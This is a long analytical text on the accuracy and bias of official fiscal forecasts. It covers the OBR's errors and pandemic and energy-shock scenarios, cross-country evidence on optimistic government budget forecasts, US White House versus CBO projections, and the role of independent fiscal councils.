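| Day-to-day departmental spending | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Welfare and similar spending | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0 |
| Departments' capital spending | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0 |

Suppose a government spends £10 billion more a year on public services and raises taxes by the same amount to pay for it. In the first year, the spending adds £4.5 billion to demand and the taxes reduce it by £3.3 billion, so demand rises by £1.2 billion. By the fifth year the effect has gone, because the OBR assumes that higher wages, interest rates and exchange rates will have displaced an equal amount of private activity.

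The OBR then adjusts these figures by judgement. The October 2024 Budget raised planned spending in 2025-26 by £60 billion and taxes by £25 billion. The standard multipliers implied that this would lift demand by about 0.8 per cent of GDP. The OBR cut the figure to 0.6 because it thought the economy was close to capacity and interest rates would rise in response. With an elasticity of 1.1, an extra 0.6 per cent of GDP brings in roughly £8 billion of tax, so the multiplier determines how much of a spending increase appears to pay for itself in the early years.

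Critics, including the New Economics Foundation, a think tank, argue that the OBR's multipliers were too low and faded too fast. The OBR tested the first claim against growth in 2025, which was 1.4 per cent against a forecast of 2.0 per cent. The shortfall was about as large as the estimated effect of the Budget on demand, and the OBR concluded that its multipliers were unlikely to have been too low.

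One year's growth is weak evidence, as the OBR accepts, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the Budget. If the true effect was 1.0 per cent instead of 0.6, the OBR's forecast of growth before the new measures must have been about one point too high. That is around three times its typical error a year ahead, but US tariffs, higher energy prices and the shutdown at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover all held growth back that year. The OBR may also have counted part of the effect twice, because departments had begun spending some of the money before the Budget and the recent data already included it. The test makes a much larger multiplier unlikely, but it does not yet show how fast the effect fades.

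### Why borrowing was £65 billion above forecast

When the OBR evaluates an old budget forecast, it sorts the difference from the outturn into four categories:

- **Policy changes** are the effects of measures announced after the forecast, at the value the government first put on them.
- **Economic factors** are the effects of earnings, inflation, interest rates and so on turning out differently.
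- **Classification changes** occur when statisticians move an item into or out of the public sector.
- **Fiscal forecasting differences** are whatever remains, including faults in the tax and spending models, judgements about recent receipts and mistaken costings.

In March 2024 the OBR forecast borrowing of £87 billion for 2024-25, and the outturn was £152 billion. Receipts were only £0.4 billion below forecast, while spending was £64 billion above it, as a chart in the OBR's June 2026 evaluation shows. Adding up the evaluation's figures for each tax and spending line gives the causes:

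| Cause (£ billion) | Receipts | Spending | Borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy changes | +1 | +26 | +25 |
| Economic factors | +20 | +18 | −2 |
| Classification changes | −1 | +1 | +2 |
| Fiscal forecasting differences | −20 | +19 | +40 |
| Total | 0 | +64 | +65 |

The forecasters are not to blame for the £25 billion for policy, which is mostly the new government's extra money for departments, because they have to follow stated policy. This rule can take a forecast far from what everyone expects, as it has with fuel duty. Governments have kept promising to raise the duty with inflation but have not raised it since 2011, so the OBR has repeatedly forecast too much revenue from it. If the freeze continues, the margin against the government's main target in 2029-30 will be £10 billion instead of £15 billion.

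The economic factors in the budget forecast error almost cancelled out, so their small total does not mean that the economic forecast was good. Higher than expected inflation and pay growth brought in more tax, while higher inflation and interest rates added a similar amount to debt interest. The OBR took its interest rate assumption from financial markets, and Bank Rate turned out half a percentage point higher. But the OBR used its own judgement to forecast earnings growth of 3.1 per cent, and the outturn was 5.6 per cent.

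The remaining £40 billion is the largest item and bears most directly on the forecasting of taxes and spending. Corporation tax accounts for £9 billion, mostly from small companies, and income tax and National Insurance for another £7 billion, mainly because self-employed people and business partners paid less than expected. Departments spent £4 billion more of their capital budgets than the OBR had assumed, a mistake it had also made for the previous year. Some of the £40 billion does not come from judgement. About £9 billion arose in the adjustments that reconcile the Treasury's records with the national accounts, and large later revisions to local government spending added more.

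The same calculation for the March 2023 forecast, which put borrowing in 2024-25 at £85 billion, gives a fiscal forecasting difference of £39 billion. Both forecasts were for the same year, so any late revision to that year's data would affect both differences, and together they do not necessarily show a persistent fault. Outside forecasters also missed the rise in borrowing. In early 2024 their median forecast was 3.4 per cent of GDP and the OBR's was 3.0, measured on the same basis, against an outturn of 5.2.

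### The pandemic scenarios of July 2020

The OBR published its March 2020 forecast shortly before the first lockdown, and the pandemic put it out of date almost at once. In July it published three scenarios instead. In the most favourable, output regained its earlier peak by early 2021. In the central scenario, the recovery took until the end of 2022, with some lasting damage to productivity and employment. In the worst, it took until the third quarter of 2024.

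The scenarios did well in the short run. Borrowing in the first two years was between the favourable and central cases, and the path of real GDP was broadly between them too. For 2024-25, five years out, the central scenario projected borrowing of around 5 per cent of GDP, and the outturn was 5.2 per cent.

That accuracy came from two large errors that offset each other. Spending was £216 billion, or 20 per cent, above the central scenario, and receipts were £180 billion, or 19 per cent, above it. Inflation explains much of both errors. Prices rose by 24 per cent over the period, against 8 per cent in the scenario, and this raised benefits and debt interest as well as the value of wages and sales. Governments also spent more on public services and froze tax thresholds. Some offsetting was therefore to be expected, but the errors could have offset each other much less closely. In cash, borrowing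 was still £36 billion higher than in the scenario, an error of almost a third. Borrowing as a share of GDP, taken alone, made the scenario look much more accurate than it was.

The OBR could not have included the invasion of Ukraine in its central scenario, but it made matters worse by giving all three scenarios the same path for inflation. It expected the pandemic to reduce supply and demand together, without much pressure on prices, and varied only the speed of recovery and the lasting damage. Demand recovered faster than supply, and prices were already rising quickly in 2021, before the war. Readers who judged the uncertainty by the gap between the best and worst cases would have seen none about inflation, which turned out to matter most.

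### The energy shock of 2022

After Russia invaded Ukraine, the OBR had to judge how higher energy prices would spread through the economy. The direct effect, on fuel and household energy bills, was fairly easy to calculate once energy prices were known, though markets predicted those prices very poorly. Second-round effects arise when workers seek higher pay to make up for higher prices, and firms raise their own prices to cover the cost. In March 2022 the OBR assumed that these effects would add 25 per cent to the direct effect, and a year later it assumed closer to 50 per cent. If energy directly adds 4 percentage points to inflation, the first assumption gives a total of 5 points and the second about 6.

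The OBR gives three reasons for the underestimate. Price rises may pass through more strongly when inflation is already high, workers had unusual bargaining power because jobs were plentiful, and higher interest rates took longer to reduce demand because more households had fixed-rate mortgages. Each is plausible, but the OBR identified them afterwards, and one episode is not enough to determine how much each contributed.

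Some of the error was avoidable. In March 2023, a year into the shock, the OBR forecast inflation of 0.9 per cent for 2024, while the median outside forecast was 2.4 per cent and actual inflation was 2.5 per cent. It also expected households to save less to protect their spending. Instead, the saving rate rose from about 2¾ per cent in 2023 to 6¼ per cent in 2024, and consumer spending fell.

Inflation first affected the public finances by raising the cost of benefits and index-linked debt. Interest on that debt rose from £36 billion to £68 billion in a year. The government spent £51 billion in 2022-23 on support for households and firms, net of new windfall taxes on energy producers. Those taxes later raised much less than first forecast because energy prices fell. Receipts grew strongly only when pay caught up, and by then higher interest rates were also adding to debt costs. Borrowing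 was £44 billion above the OBR's October 2021 forecast in 2022-23 and £73 billion above it in 2023-24.

When energy prices jumped again in 2026, the OBR published a scenario in which they rise further, and this time it showed the effect of each judgement separately. In 2031-32, the higher energy prices alone would add £4 billion to borrowing, and higher interest rates would add more. Second-round effects on wages, if they occurred, would reduce borrowing by £13 billion, because workers on higher pay would pay more tax under frozen thresholds. A judgement about wage bargaining can therefore change forecast borrowing by almost as much as the government's whole margin.

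That £13 billion saving assumes that departments keep the same cash budgets while prices rise. The OBR estimates that restoring what those budgets could buy would cost another £13 billion. After 2021, governments repeatedly chose to provide some of that money.

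## How incentives bias official forecasts

Because so much depends on a forecaster's judgement, ministers, lenders and forecasters often have a reason to prefer one answer to another. But a biased forecast does not prove that anyone acted on that preference. Forecasters can be honestly wrong in the same direction for years, as the OBR was about productivity. They can also lean to one side because errors in the other direction would do more harm, or because they are under pressure to produce a convenient number. These causes can produce the same average error, so researchers have to look at when and where the errors occur to distinguish them.

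### Caution

Suppose that a finance ministry plans its spending around a revenue forecast. If revenue falls short, the ministry has to cut budgets in the middle of the year. If revenue is higher than forecast, it has only postponed some spending. Let each pound of overestimated revenue cost the ministry three times as much as each pound of underestimated revenue, and let p be the probability that revenue falls below the forecast. Raising the forecast by a pound adds 3 to the cost with probability p and saves 1 with probability 1 − p. This is worthwhile as long as 3p is less than 1 − p, so the best forecast is the one at which p is a quarter, the 25th percentile of the possible outcomes. The general rule is

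p = cost of underestimating / (cost of underestimating + cost of overestimating)

If the possible outcomes follow a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, the 25th percentile is 100 − 0.674 × 10, or 93.3. The best forecast depends on both the costs and the uncertainty:

| Cost of overestimating, relative to underestimating | Percentile | Best forecast, standard deviation 5 | Best forecast, standard deviation 10 |
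|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50th | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 33rd | 97.8 | 95.7 |
| 3 | 25th | 96.6 | 93.3 |
| 9 | 10th | 93.6 | 87.2 |

If a ministry forecasts 93.3, revenue will exceed the forecast in three years out of four, and by 6.7 on average across all years. The ministry does worse on the usual tests, with an RMSE of 12.1 against 10 for a forecast of 100, but the average cost of its errors is a fifth lower.

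The bias is proportional to the standard deviation, so a cautious ministry's forecasts become more biased the further ahead it looks. By the same arithmetic, a government that thinks needless spending cuts are three times as bad as unexpected borrowing should forecast 106.7. That would look like wishful thinking to an outsider, though the government may have weighed the two risks carefully. Both 93.3 and 106.7 mislead people who take them for the middle of the range. The cautious ministry could avoid this by publishing 100 and explaining that it plans its spending on 93.3.

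### Who wants which number

A government that has to keep its planned deficit under a limit benefits from an optimistic growth forecast, which lets it meet the limit without losing votes by raising taxes. The error shows up two or three years later, when ministers can blame events or may have left office.

Some rules limit the structural deficit, which is the deficit after removing the effect of the output gap. A government can also appear to meet such a rule by overstating how far output is below potential. If each point of output changes the budget balance by half a point, a country with a deficit of 3 per cent of GDP and an output gap of −1 per cent has a structural deficit of 2.5 per cent. If the ministry puts the gap at −3 per cent instead, the estimated structural deficit falls to 1.5 per cent. Frankel and Schreger (2013), in *Over-optimistic official forecasts and fiscal rules in the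 eurozone*, point out that such claims are hard to disprove.

The incentive changes when the law requires the budget to balance at the end of the year. An optimistic forecast then delays cuts by only a few months, so the ministry has good reason to be cautious. A low revenue forecast also helps a finance minister refuse colleagues' requests, and any surplus is good news later.

Central banks forecast the inflation they are responsible for controlling. A central bank that forecast inflation of 3 per cent in three years' time, against a target of 2 per cent, would be announcing that it expected to fail. Its forecast may also influence the pay and prices that people set. In the Federal Reserve's projections of September 2025, included in the forecast comparison in the 2027 Budget papers (White House, 2026), the median policymaker expected inflation of 2.1 per cent in 2027 and 2.0 per cent, the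 target, in every later year. Each policymaker assumes that interest rates will be at the level they consider appropriate, which comes close to assuming that inflation will return to target.

It is difficult to show that this incentive affects accuracy. The Bank of England underestimated inflation after mid-2021, but so did other central banks. Faust and Wright found the Federal Reserve staff's inflation forecasts very accurate, but the staff wrote them for an internal document that stayed secret for five years, so they had less reason to worry about public reaction.

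The IMF has to believe that the governments it lends to can repay. Suppose a country's debt is 120 per cent of GDP and the interest rate is 4 per cent. If nominal GDP also grows by 4 per cent a year, the debt ratio is stable without a surplus before interest. If it grows by only 2 per cent, the government needs a surplus before interest of about 2.4 per cent of GDP to hold the ratio steady. A higher growth forecast therefore makes the loan easier to justify and the spending cuts smaller, which suits both the IMF and the borrower.

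### Slow revision

Forecasters also have reputations to protect. One who cuts a growth forecast from 2 per cent to 1 in a single round has to explain why the last forecast was so high, and one who then raises it again looks worse. Suppose that the forecaster's best estimate is x but that they publish the figure, f, that minimises

(f − x)² + c × (f − previous forecast)²

where c is how much they dislike revisions compared with errors. The solution is to move 1/(1 + c) of the way from the previous forecast to x. If c is 1, they move halfway. When bad news lowers x from 2 to 1, the published forecasts are 1.5, 1.25, 1.13 and 1.06. One piece of news has produced four downgrades in a row.

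Researchers can test for this without waiting for the actual figures. A forecaster who uses all available information revises the forecast only in response to news, which is unpredictable, so one revision should not help predict the next. In the example, each revision is half the previous one plus half of any new information, so successive revisions have a correlation of 0.5. William Nordhaus proposed tests of this kind in 1987.

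Predictable revisions can also have innocent causes. A forecaster may underestimate how reliable the latest data are. The average of many forecasters' predictions can move slowly even if each forecaster revises in full, because some hear the news later than others. Pedersen's finding of persistence in economists' predictions is consistent with either explanation or with a concern for reputation. The small steps that Bernanke criticised at the Bank of England may come as much from a committee's working methods as from embarrassment. Not every official forecaster behaves this way, since the Dutch experts' adjustments were uncorrelated from one round to the next.

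### Budget forecasts in 33 countries

*Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (Frankel, 2011) compares official forecasts from 33 countries, 26 of them European, with what happened. It measures errors as forecast minus outturn, so a positive figure means the government was too optimistic. The figures in the rest of this section follow the same convention.

| Years ahead | Average error, budget balance (% of GDP) | Average error, growth (points) | Effect on the budget of each point of unexpected growth (% of GDP) |
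|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 0.49 |

Multiplying the last two columns gives a rough estimate of how much of the budget error came from growth. Growth accounted for nearly all of the error one year ahead and about three-fifths of it three years ahead (0.9 out of 1.5 per cent of GDP). The rest came from taxes and spending.

The bias was larger in booms. For every percentage point by which output exceeded its trend when the government made its forecast, the overestimate of the budget balance three years ahead rose by 0.29 per cent of GDP. A government would typically overestimate the balance by 2.2 per cent of GDP if the economy were 3 per cent above trend, against 1.4 per cent if it were at trend. Frankel found that forecasts were also more optimistic in slumps than in normal times. Governments tended to expect booms to last and slumps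 to end quickly. This could explain why many failed to run surpluses before 2008, since a government that expects a boom to continue sees no need to save.

Britain and the United States were among the most optimistic, overestimating their budget balances three years ahead by an average of about 3 per cent of GDP. This was roughly the size of their average deficits, so on average they forecast that the deficit would disappear. Canada, New Zealand and South Africa were too pessimistic on average, and so was Chile, where independent panels make the key judgements.

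Two features of the study probably exaggerate the bias or its link to booms. Many of the European series run only from 2001 to 2009, so the deep recession at the end accounts for a large part of the three-year errors. Frankel also measured booms against a trend fitted to the whole period. The recession pulls down that trend, which makes 2007 look like more of a boom, and it also makes that year's forecasts look too optimistic. Frankel and Schreger later got similar results when they replaced the output gap with recent growth, which is somewhat reassuring.

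They also left out countries with less than a decade of data and extended the sample to 2011. In the remaining 24 countries, forecasts overestimated the budget balance by an average of 0.3, 0.9 and 1.9 per cent of GDP at one, two and three years ahead.

Frankel also considers a different explanation, that forecasts are biased because officials use them as targets. A budget forecast is partly a plan, and parliaments and ministers may spend more than the plan allows. Some officials may expect this and still publish an ambitious figure, hoping it will lead to a better result than a realistic one would.

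### The 3 per cent limit

The euro area offers a clearer test of how incentives bias forecasts, because the Stability and Growth Pact caps its members' deficits at 3 per cent of GDP. All European Union governments submit forecasts under the pact, but only euro members face the threat of sanctions.

Frankel and Schreger found that before the financial crisis, only one euro-area forecast for two years ahead showed a deficit above the legal limit of 3 per cent. Actual deficits showed no such cutoff, and euro members broke the limit more often than other countries did. An honest mistake about growth could make every deficit forecast too low, but it would not make the forecasts stop at the limit.

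Greece was an extreme case. In 2000 its government forecast that the deficit would fall below 2 per cent of GDP in one year and below 1 per cent in two, and become a surplus in three. The deficit turned out to be between 4 and 5 per cent. The government made similar forecasts every year for the next decade.

Across 17 European countries, governments with larger deficits expected a faster improvement than they achieved. The table shows how much more improvement went with each extra percentage point of deficit at the time of the forecast, after allowing for the output gap:

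| Years ahead | Forecast improvement (points) | Actual improvement (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.13 |

Among countries with deficits already above the limit of 3 per cent of GDP, euro members made more optimistic forecasts than countries outside the euro, by about 1.8 per cent of GDP one year ahead and 2.2 per cent two years ahead. Euro membership by itself did not make forecasts significantly more optimistic. These estimates allow for anything that affected all countries in the same year, such as the crisis.

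The regressions are weaker evidence than the absence of forecasts above 3 per cent. When Frankel and Schreger allowed the effect of the deficit's size to differ between euro members and other countries, the extra effect of crossing the limit was no longer statistically significant. Countries over the limit have large deficits by definition, so a regression on about 240 forecasts cannot easily separate a reaction to the rule from general optimism about large deficits in the euro area.

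Frankel's earlier study found that in the five years before countries joined the euro, their growth forecasts were too optimistic but their budget forecasts were not. Admission depended on the deficits they recorded, so an optimistic budget forecast would not have helped them. After they joined, they could postpone a reprimand by promising future improvement. The timing of the budget bias is consistent with this incentive, but the incentive explains the optimism about growth before entry less well.

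### Telling an incentive from a mistake

Private forecasters do not face sanctions for admitting that a deficit will exceed 3 per cent. If they make the same errors as governments at the same time, the cause is probably an unforeseen shock. Frankel and Schreger (2016), in *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts*, matched official forecasts with the average of private ones that Consensus Economics had collected within two months of the official date. Their data covered growth forecasts for 26 countries but budget forecasts for only 12.

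| Average error | Official | Private | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget balance, one year ahead (% of GDP) | 0.34 | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| Budget balance, two years ahead (% of GDP) | 1.06 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Growth, one year ahead (points) | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Growth, two years ahead (points) | 1.24 | 1.11 | 0.14 |

The differences between official and private forecast errors are statistically significant, although most of the average errors are not. An unexpected recession adds to both errors but cancels out when one is subtracted from the other, so the difference is much less noisy.

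Private forecasters shared about nine-tenths of governments' optimism about growth two years ahead, so most of the bias that Frankel found in growth forecasts was probably honest error. But nearly half of the optimistic error in governments' budget forecasts two years ahead was theirs alone. Private forecasts of euro countries' deficits also showed no gap at the 3 per cent limit. Private forecasters often predicted that countries would break the limit, and they were usually right.

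The size of the difference depends on the sample. An earlier draft of the paper included budget forecasts from countries whose financial year differs from the calendar year, such as Britain and Canada. In that sample, official budget forecasts were more optimistic by only 0.09 per cent of GDP one year ahead, which could easily be chance, and by 0.17 per cent two years ahead. The evidence of a general bias in budget forecasts is therefore less secure than the evidence about the 3 per cent limit.

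Comparing official forecasts with private ones can also give a misleading measure of bias. Private forecasters read the official forecast and may move towards it. If growth is likely to be 1 per cent but the government forecasts 2 and private forecasters compromise on 1.5, the difference between the forecasts is only half of the government's bias. The comparison can instead overstate the bias if private forecasters doubt that a government will carry out its plans. The gap then reflects those doubts, and the government's economists may have made no error.

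Forecasts by independent public bodies are not always a better benchmark. Frankel and Schreger cite a study by Merola and Pérez, which found that the European Commission's forecasts were no more accurate than those of national governments and responded to similar political factors. The Commission may depend on governments for information. Frankel and Schreger also say that countries can pressure the IMF and the OECD before these organisations publish their outlooks.

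Other researchers have used elections to test for political bias. Where the law fixes election dates years in advance, unexpected economic shocks are no more likely in election years than in others, so if forecasts are regularly more optimistic just before elections, politics is the obvious explanation. Several studies of European governments have found this pattern, and Brück and Stephan (2006) concluded that euro-area governments had manipulated their deficit forecasts before elections.

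Tests for forecast bias around elections can also pick up the effects of pre-election spending. A government that hands out money before an election will have a larger deficit than it forecast, even if officials made the forecast honestly. Some prime ministers can choose the election date and may call a vote during a boom, when forecasts tend to be too optimistic anyway. Fifteen years of data also contain only three or four elections in most countries.

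Beetsma and colleagues split the error in EU budget forecasts into two parts. The gap between the plan and the first official figures came mainly from spending above the plan. The gap between the first and final figures came mainly from statisticians revising revenue down. Overspending is more likely to reflect political choices, while the revisions come after the year is over. But the split cannot show whether officials expected the overspending when they wrote the plan.

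### Canada, Germany, US states and the IMF

Optimism varies widely between countries. The table gives the average error in budget forecasts one year ahead in Frankel and Schreger's 2016 data, as a percentage of GDP:

| Country | Official | Private | Number of forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 0.73 | 0.30 | 15 |
| United Kingdom | 0.49 | 1.49 | 11 |
| France | 0.43 | 0.19 | 15 |
| United States | 0.21 | 0.30 | 20 |
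| Germany | −0.31 | −0.17 | 14 |
| Canada | −0.86 | −0.82 | 19 |

Canada underestimated its deficits in the late 1980s and early 1990s, then overestimated them from 1994 to 2004. Frankel suggests that it had become cautious to reduce the risk of missing a balanced-budget target. The finance ministry did use deliberately cautious assumptions in those years and set aside a reserve for surprises, which makes sense if missing the target does more harm than beating it. Yet private forecasters, who had no political reason to fear a deficit, were almost exactly as pessimistic. Either they followed the ministry or Canada's finances improved by more than anyone expected. The ministry's caution is well documented, but the comparison with private forecasters does not show that it caused the errors.

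German tax estimates come from a working party that includes the federal and state finance ministries, the central bank and research institutes. The group starts from the federal government's growth forecast, so optimism about growth could affect the estimates even if the experts add none of their own. From 1999 onwards, the government overestimated growth by 0.3 percentage points one year ahead and 0.6 points two years ahead, but the budget balance was better than forecast by 0.3 and 0.2 per cent of GDP respectively, so caution elsewhere in the process offset the growth error. This is only indirect evidence about the tax estimates, because the budget balance also includes spending and interest. The result also depends on the period, as earlier studies covering 1991 to 2004 found German budget forecasts too optimistic.

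Almost all US states have some legal requirement to balance their budgets, which should make their forecasts cautious. Daniel Feenberg and colleagues found in 1989 that New Jersey, Massachusetts and Maryland had all systematically underestimated their revenue. But Boylan (2008), whom Frankel and Schreger cite, found a bias linked to election years in state forecasts. Governors may face both incentives, and an average over all years would hide how the bias changes in election years.

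In 2014 the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office reported that the IMF's growth forecasts for borrowing countries were unbiased in most cases but tended to be too optimistic for the largest and most prominent loans. When the IMF first lent to Greece in 2010, it projected that output would fall by about 5½ per cent between 2009 and 2012, but output fell by 17 per cent. The pattern fits the IMF's incentives as a lender, because the largest loans are the hardest to refuse. But these loans also go to countries in the deepest crises, whose economies are the hardest to forecast.

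### The White House and the Congressional Budget Office

Two US government bodies with different incentives publish official forecasts. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) works for the president and prepares the budget. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) works for Congress and aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes under current law (CBO 2026). The table compares the assumptions that the White House settled in November 2025 for the president's 2027 Budget with those of the CBO and of Blue Chip, a survey of private forecasters.

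| Per cent | White House | CBO | Blue Chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in 2026 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Growth in 2030 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Unemployment rate in 2035 | 3.7 | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| Ten-year interest rate in 2035 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 4.0 |

The White House forecast was close to the others on inflation and short-term interest rates. It differed on growth, unemployment and long-term interest rates, and each difference made the budget look healthier. It had growth averaging 3.0 per cent a year over eleven years, which would make the economy more than 13 per cent larger by the end of 2036 than in the CBO's forecast.

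The growth assumption makes a large difference to projected national debt. According to American Action Forum's *CBO's Estimate of the President's FY 2027 Budget*, debt under the president's plans would fall to 94 per cent of GDP in 2036 on the White House's assumptions and rise to 121 per cent on the CBO's. The deficit that year would be 2.6 per cent of GDP on the White House's assumptions and 6.2 per cent on the CBO's. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wants to reduce the deficit to about 3 per cent, according to a report by Lawder and Cowan, so whether the plan appears to meet that goal depends largely on the growth assumption.

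The American Action Forum, a think tank, attributes a $7.8 trillion revenue gap to the different growth rates. The White House's own rule of thumb is that growth one point lower in every year to 2036 would reduce receipts by $4.4 trillion, so a 1.2-point difference in growth would account for only about $5.2 trillion. The rest must come from other assumptions, such as the share of GDP that the government collects in tax.

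The White House defends the difference by saying that its forecast assumes Congress and the administration will carry out the president's policies, while the CBO's assumes that current law will not change. This is a fair objection to a simple comparison. But the CBO's forecast already included the large tax act of 2025, so the remaining proposals, such as deregulation and higher energy production, would have to raise annual growth by more than a percentage point for a decade. The economics blog post *What Drives the Administration's Trend GDP Forecast?* (Econbrowser, 2026) traces the forecast to the productivity trend of 1948 to 1963. The OBR's experience shows that assuming a return to an earlier era is risky.

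The CBO's rule has weaknesses too. Frankel notes that Congress has passed tax cuts with expiry dates it did not intend to enforce, which required the CBO to forecast more revenue than anyone expected.

Since 2002, under presidents of both parties, the White House has overestimated average growth over the next two years by 1.0 percentage point, according to its own budget papers. The CBO and Blue Chip have each overestimated it by 0.4 points. The comparison suggests that 0.4 points of the White House's error were a common mistake and the other 0.6 came from something particular to the White House. That could be wishful thinking or policies that Congress never passed, and the average error is not enough to tell which. All three overestimated short-term interest rates six years ahead by almost the same amount, 1.8 or 1.9 points, which looks like honest error.

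The bias has also varied between administrations. A study by Alan Auerbach, which Frankel cites, found that OMB overestimated revenue from 1986 to 1993 and underestimated it from 1993 to 1999. In 2001 the White House forecast surpluses of nearly $5 trillion over ten years, which helped it win support for tax cuts. The outlook soon became a deficit of similar size.

One year of growth figures can prove little. Output grew by 2.0 per cent over 2025. The White House had forecast 1.8 per cent and the CBO 1.4, so the White House was closer, although it had about two more months of data. In 2026 the economy grew at annual rates of 2.1 per cent in the first quarter and 1.5 per cent in the second (Halaschak 2026, *Economy expanded at 1.5% rate in second quarter of 2026*). To match the White House's forecast of 3.5 per cent for the year, it would have had to grow at an annual rate of 5.2 per cent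 in the second half. To match the CBO's forecast, it would have had to grow at 2.6 per cent. In August, Chinn (2026) found in *Waiting for the Troika Mid-Session Review Forecast* that output was close to the average private forecast from April.

CBO (2026) gave about a two-thirds chance that growth in 2026 would be between 0.5 and 3.9 per cent. If its distribution was roughly normal, the chance of growth of 3.5 per cent or more was nearly one in four. Growth below 3.5 per cent in 2026 would therefore be weak evidence that a forecast of 3.5 per cent was biased. A forecast that growth will average 3 per cent over eleven years is a much stronger claim, but nobody will be able to check it until 2037.

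## Safeguards against biased judgement

### Independent forecasters

A finance ministry can make a budget forecast optimistic through dozens of small judgements that outsiders never see. Many countries therefore let a fiscal council make some of those judgements or criticise them. Robert Chote, the OBR's first chair, told MPs that there were about 55 such councils at the end of 2025 (Treasury Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). Of these, 18 prepare forecasts, 44 monitor the government's fiscal rules, 42 recommend policies (which the OBR does not do) and only one can hold up a budget.

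The Treasury Committee's *The Office for Budget Responsibility* (2026) names only two other councils, in Belgium and the Netherlands, that produce their government's official forecast as the OBR does. Elsewhere the ministry usually produces the official forecast, and the council assesses it or publishes a rival one. Chote thinks this works less well, because a council that only checks a forecast has to extract information from the people it may criticise.

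UK law gives the OBR access to any government information it reasonably needs, and ministers cannot appoint or dismiss members of its Budget Responsibility Committee without the consent of the Treasury Committee. Its funding is less secure, because the Treasury sets it. Chote and his successor, Richard Hughes, both said they had always had enough money, but Hughes acknowledged that a future chair without enough could only complain to MPs. The Treasury can also cause difficulty by delaying appointments. It took more than six months to nominate a replacement after Hughes resigned in December 2025.

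Since 2013, EU rules have required euro-area governments to base their budgets on economic forecasts that an independent body has produced or endorsed. For forecasts of taxes, spending and borrowing, a government need only state whether such a body was involved. The rules are therefore weakest for budget forecasts, where Frankel and Schreger's evidence of political bias is strongest. Chote described a similar problem in Britain before 2010, when the Treasury's excessive optimism came less from its growth forecast than from its forecast of corporation tax from financial firms, which few outsiders could check.

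Endorsement also leaves room for bias. Suppose that a council endorses any growth forecast within half a point of its own, and the ministry always forecasts at the upper limit. The council would endorse every forecast, but after five years the forecast level of output would be 2.5 per cent too high. If each point of output improves the budget balance by half a point, the forecast balance would be too high by about 1.2 per cent of GDP.

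### Whether independent agencies make smaller errors

An independent agency that relies on the government for information may also pick up the government's bias. Merola and Pérez (2013), in *Fiscal forecast errors*, describe this trade-off. An agency that uses only public information misses what the ministry knows about tax receipts and spending plans. If it moves towards the ministry's forecast, it gains that knowledge but also takes on some of the political bias, because it cannot separate the two.

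They work out how far a regulator should push a government towards a forecast based on public information alone, and the same formula shows how far an agency should rely on its own. Let σ_b be the standard deviation of the political bias and σ_m that of the error from missing information. If the two are independent, the best weight on the public-information forecast is

weight = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_m²)

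If political bias typically moves the government's deficit forecast by 0.5 per cent of GDP, and missing information typically moves an outsider's forecast by 1 per cent, the most accurate combination gives the outsider's forecast a weight of 0.25/1.25, or 0.2. The combined forecast has a typical error of 0.45 per cent of GDP from these two sources, against 0.5 for the government's and 1 for the outsider's. But it keeps four-fifths of the political bias, so an agency that aims only for accuracy will publish a biased figure.

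Merola and Pérez then compared budget balance forecasts made by national governments, the European Commission and the OECD for 15 European countries from 1999 to 2007. Across the whole sample, they could not distinguish the governments' errors from those of the two international bodies. In election years, the balance turned out worse relative to the forecast by 0.44 per cent of GDP. The effect was stronger for governments, but it also appeared in the Commission's and the OECD's forecasts. When they allowed for later revisions to the data, the gap between governments and the international bodies was no longer clear.

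Governments were more optimistic than the agencies in good economic times and in their spring forecasts for the current year. An honest forecast is most useful in spring because ministers can still correct a deficit then. By autumn, governments' estimates for the current year were more accurate than the agencies', probably because ministries could see their own spending.

The election result does not prove that the agencies copied a political bias, because any forecaster would miss unannounced spending before an election. Merola and Pérez suggest that national councils might do better than international bodies because they have better access to information. That is reasonable, but their study covers no national councils, so it cannot test the idea.

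### An independent forecaster that is too optimistic

The OBR has the access that Merola and Pérez recommend, but it was still too optimistic about productivity for most of its existence. Hughes told MPs that the OBR's forecasts had been more accurate and less biased than the Treasury's earlier ones over the first three years of the forecast, but further from the outturn in the fourth and fifth. The comparison is a little unfair to the OBR, which had to forecast through a pandemic and an energy crisis, whereas Hughes recalled that growth in the 2000s was always between 2.5 and 2.75 per cent. But the fiscal rules have usually applied to the later years, where the OBR did worse.

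Independence removes a motive for bias, but an independent committee can still give too much weight to the distant past or revise its forecasts too slowly. Chote said he had presided over about four cuts to the productivity forecast and that there was a limit to how much science anyone could bring to the question. According to Hughes, the 2025 cut only brought the OBR back into line with other forecasters, so the OBR had been slower than they were to lower its forecast.

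The argument for independence is that it makes such errors easier to find and correct. The OBR publishes an evaluation of its forecasts every year, so critics can measure its optimism. In 2025 it cut its productivity forecast at an inconvenient time for the government, when a finance ministry with the same evidence would have had a strong reason to wait.

The evidence that ministers choose to present can also bias an independent forecaster. Before each Budget, the Treasury submits papers to the OBR to argue that its planned measures will help the economy. Chote could not remember any paper in ten years that reported an earlier policy working less well than expected.

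Suppose that 20 small policies have no effect on output, and that estimates of their effects vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05 per cent of GDP. About ten of the estimates will be positive, averaging 0.04 per cent. If the Treasury submits only those ten and the OBR accepts them all, forecast output will be 0.4 per cent too high.

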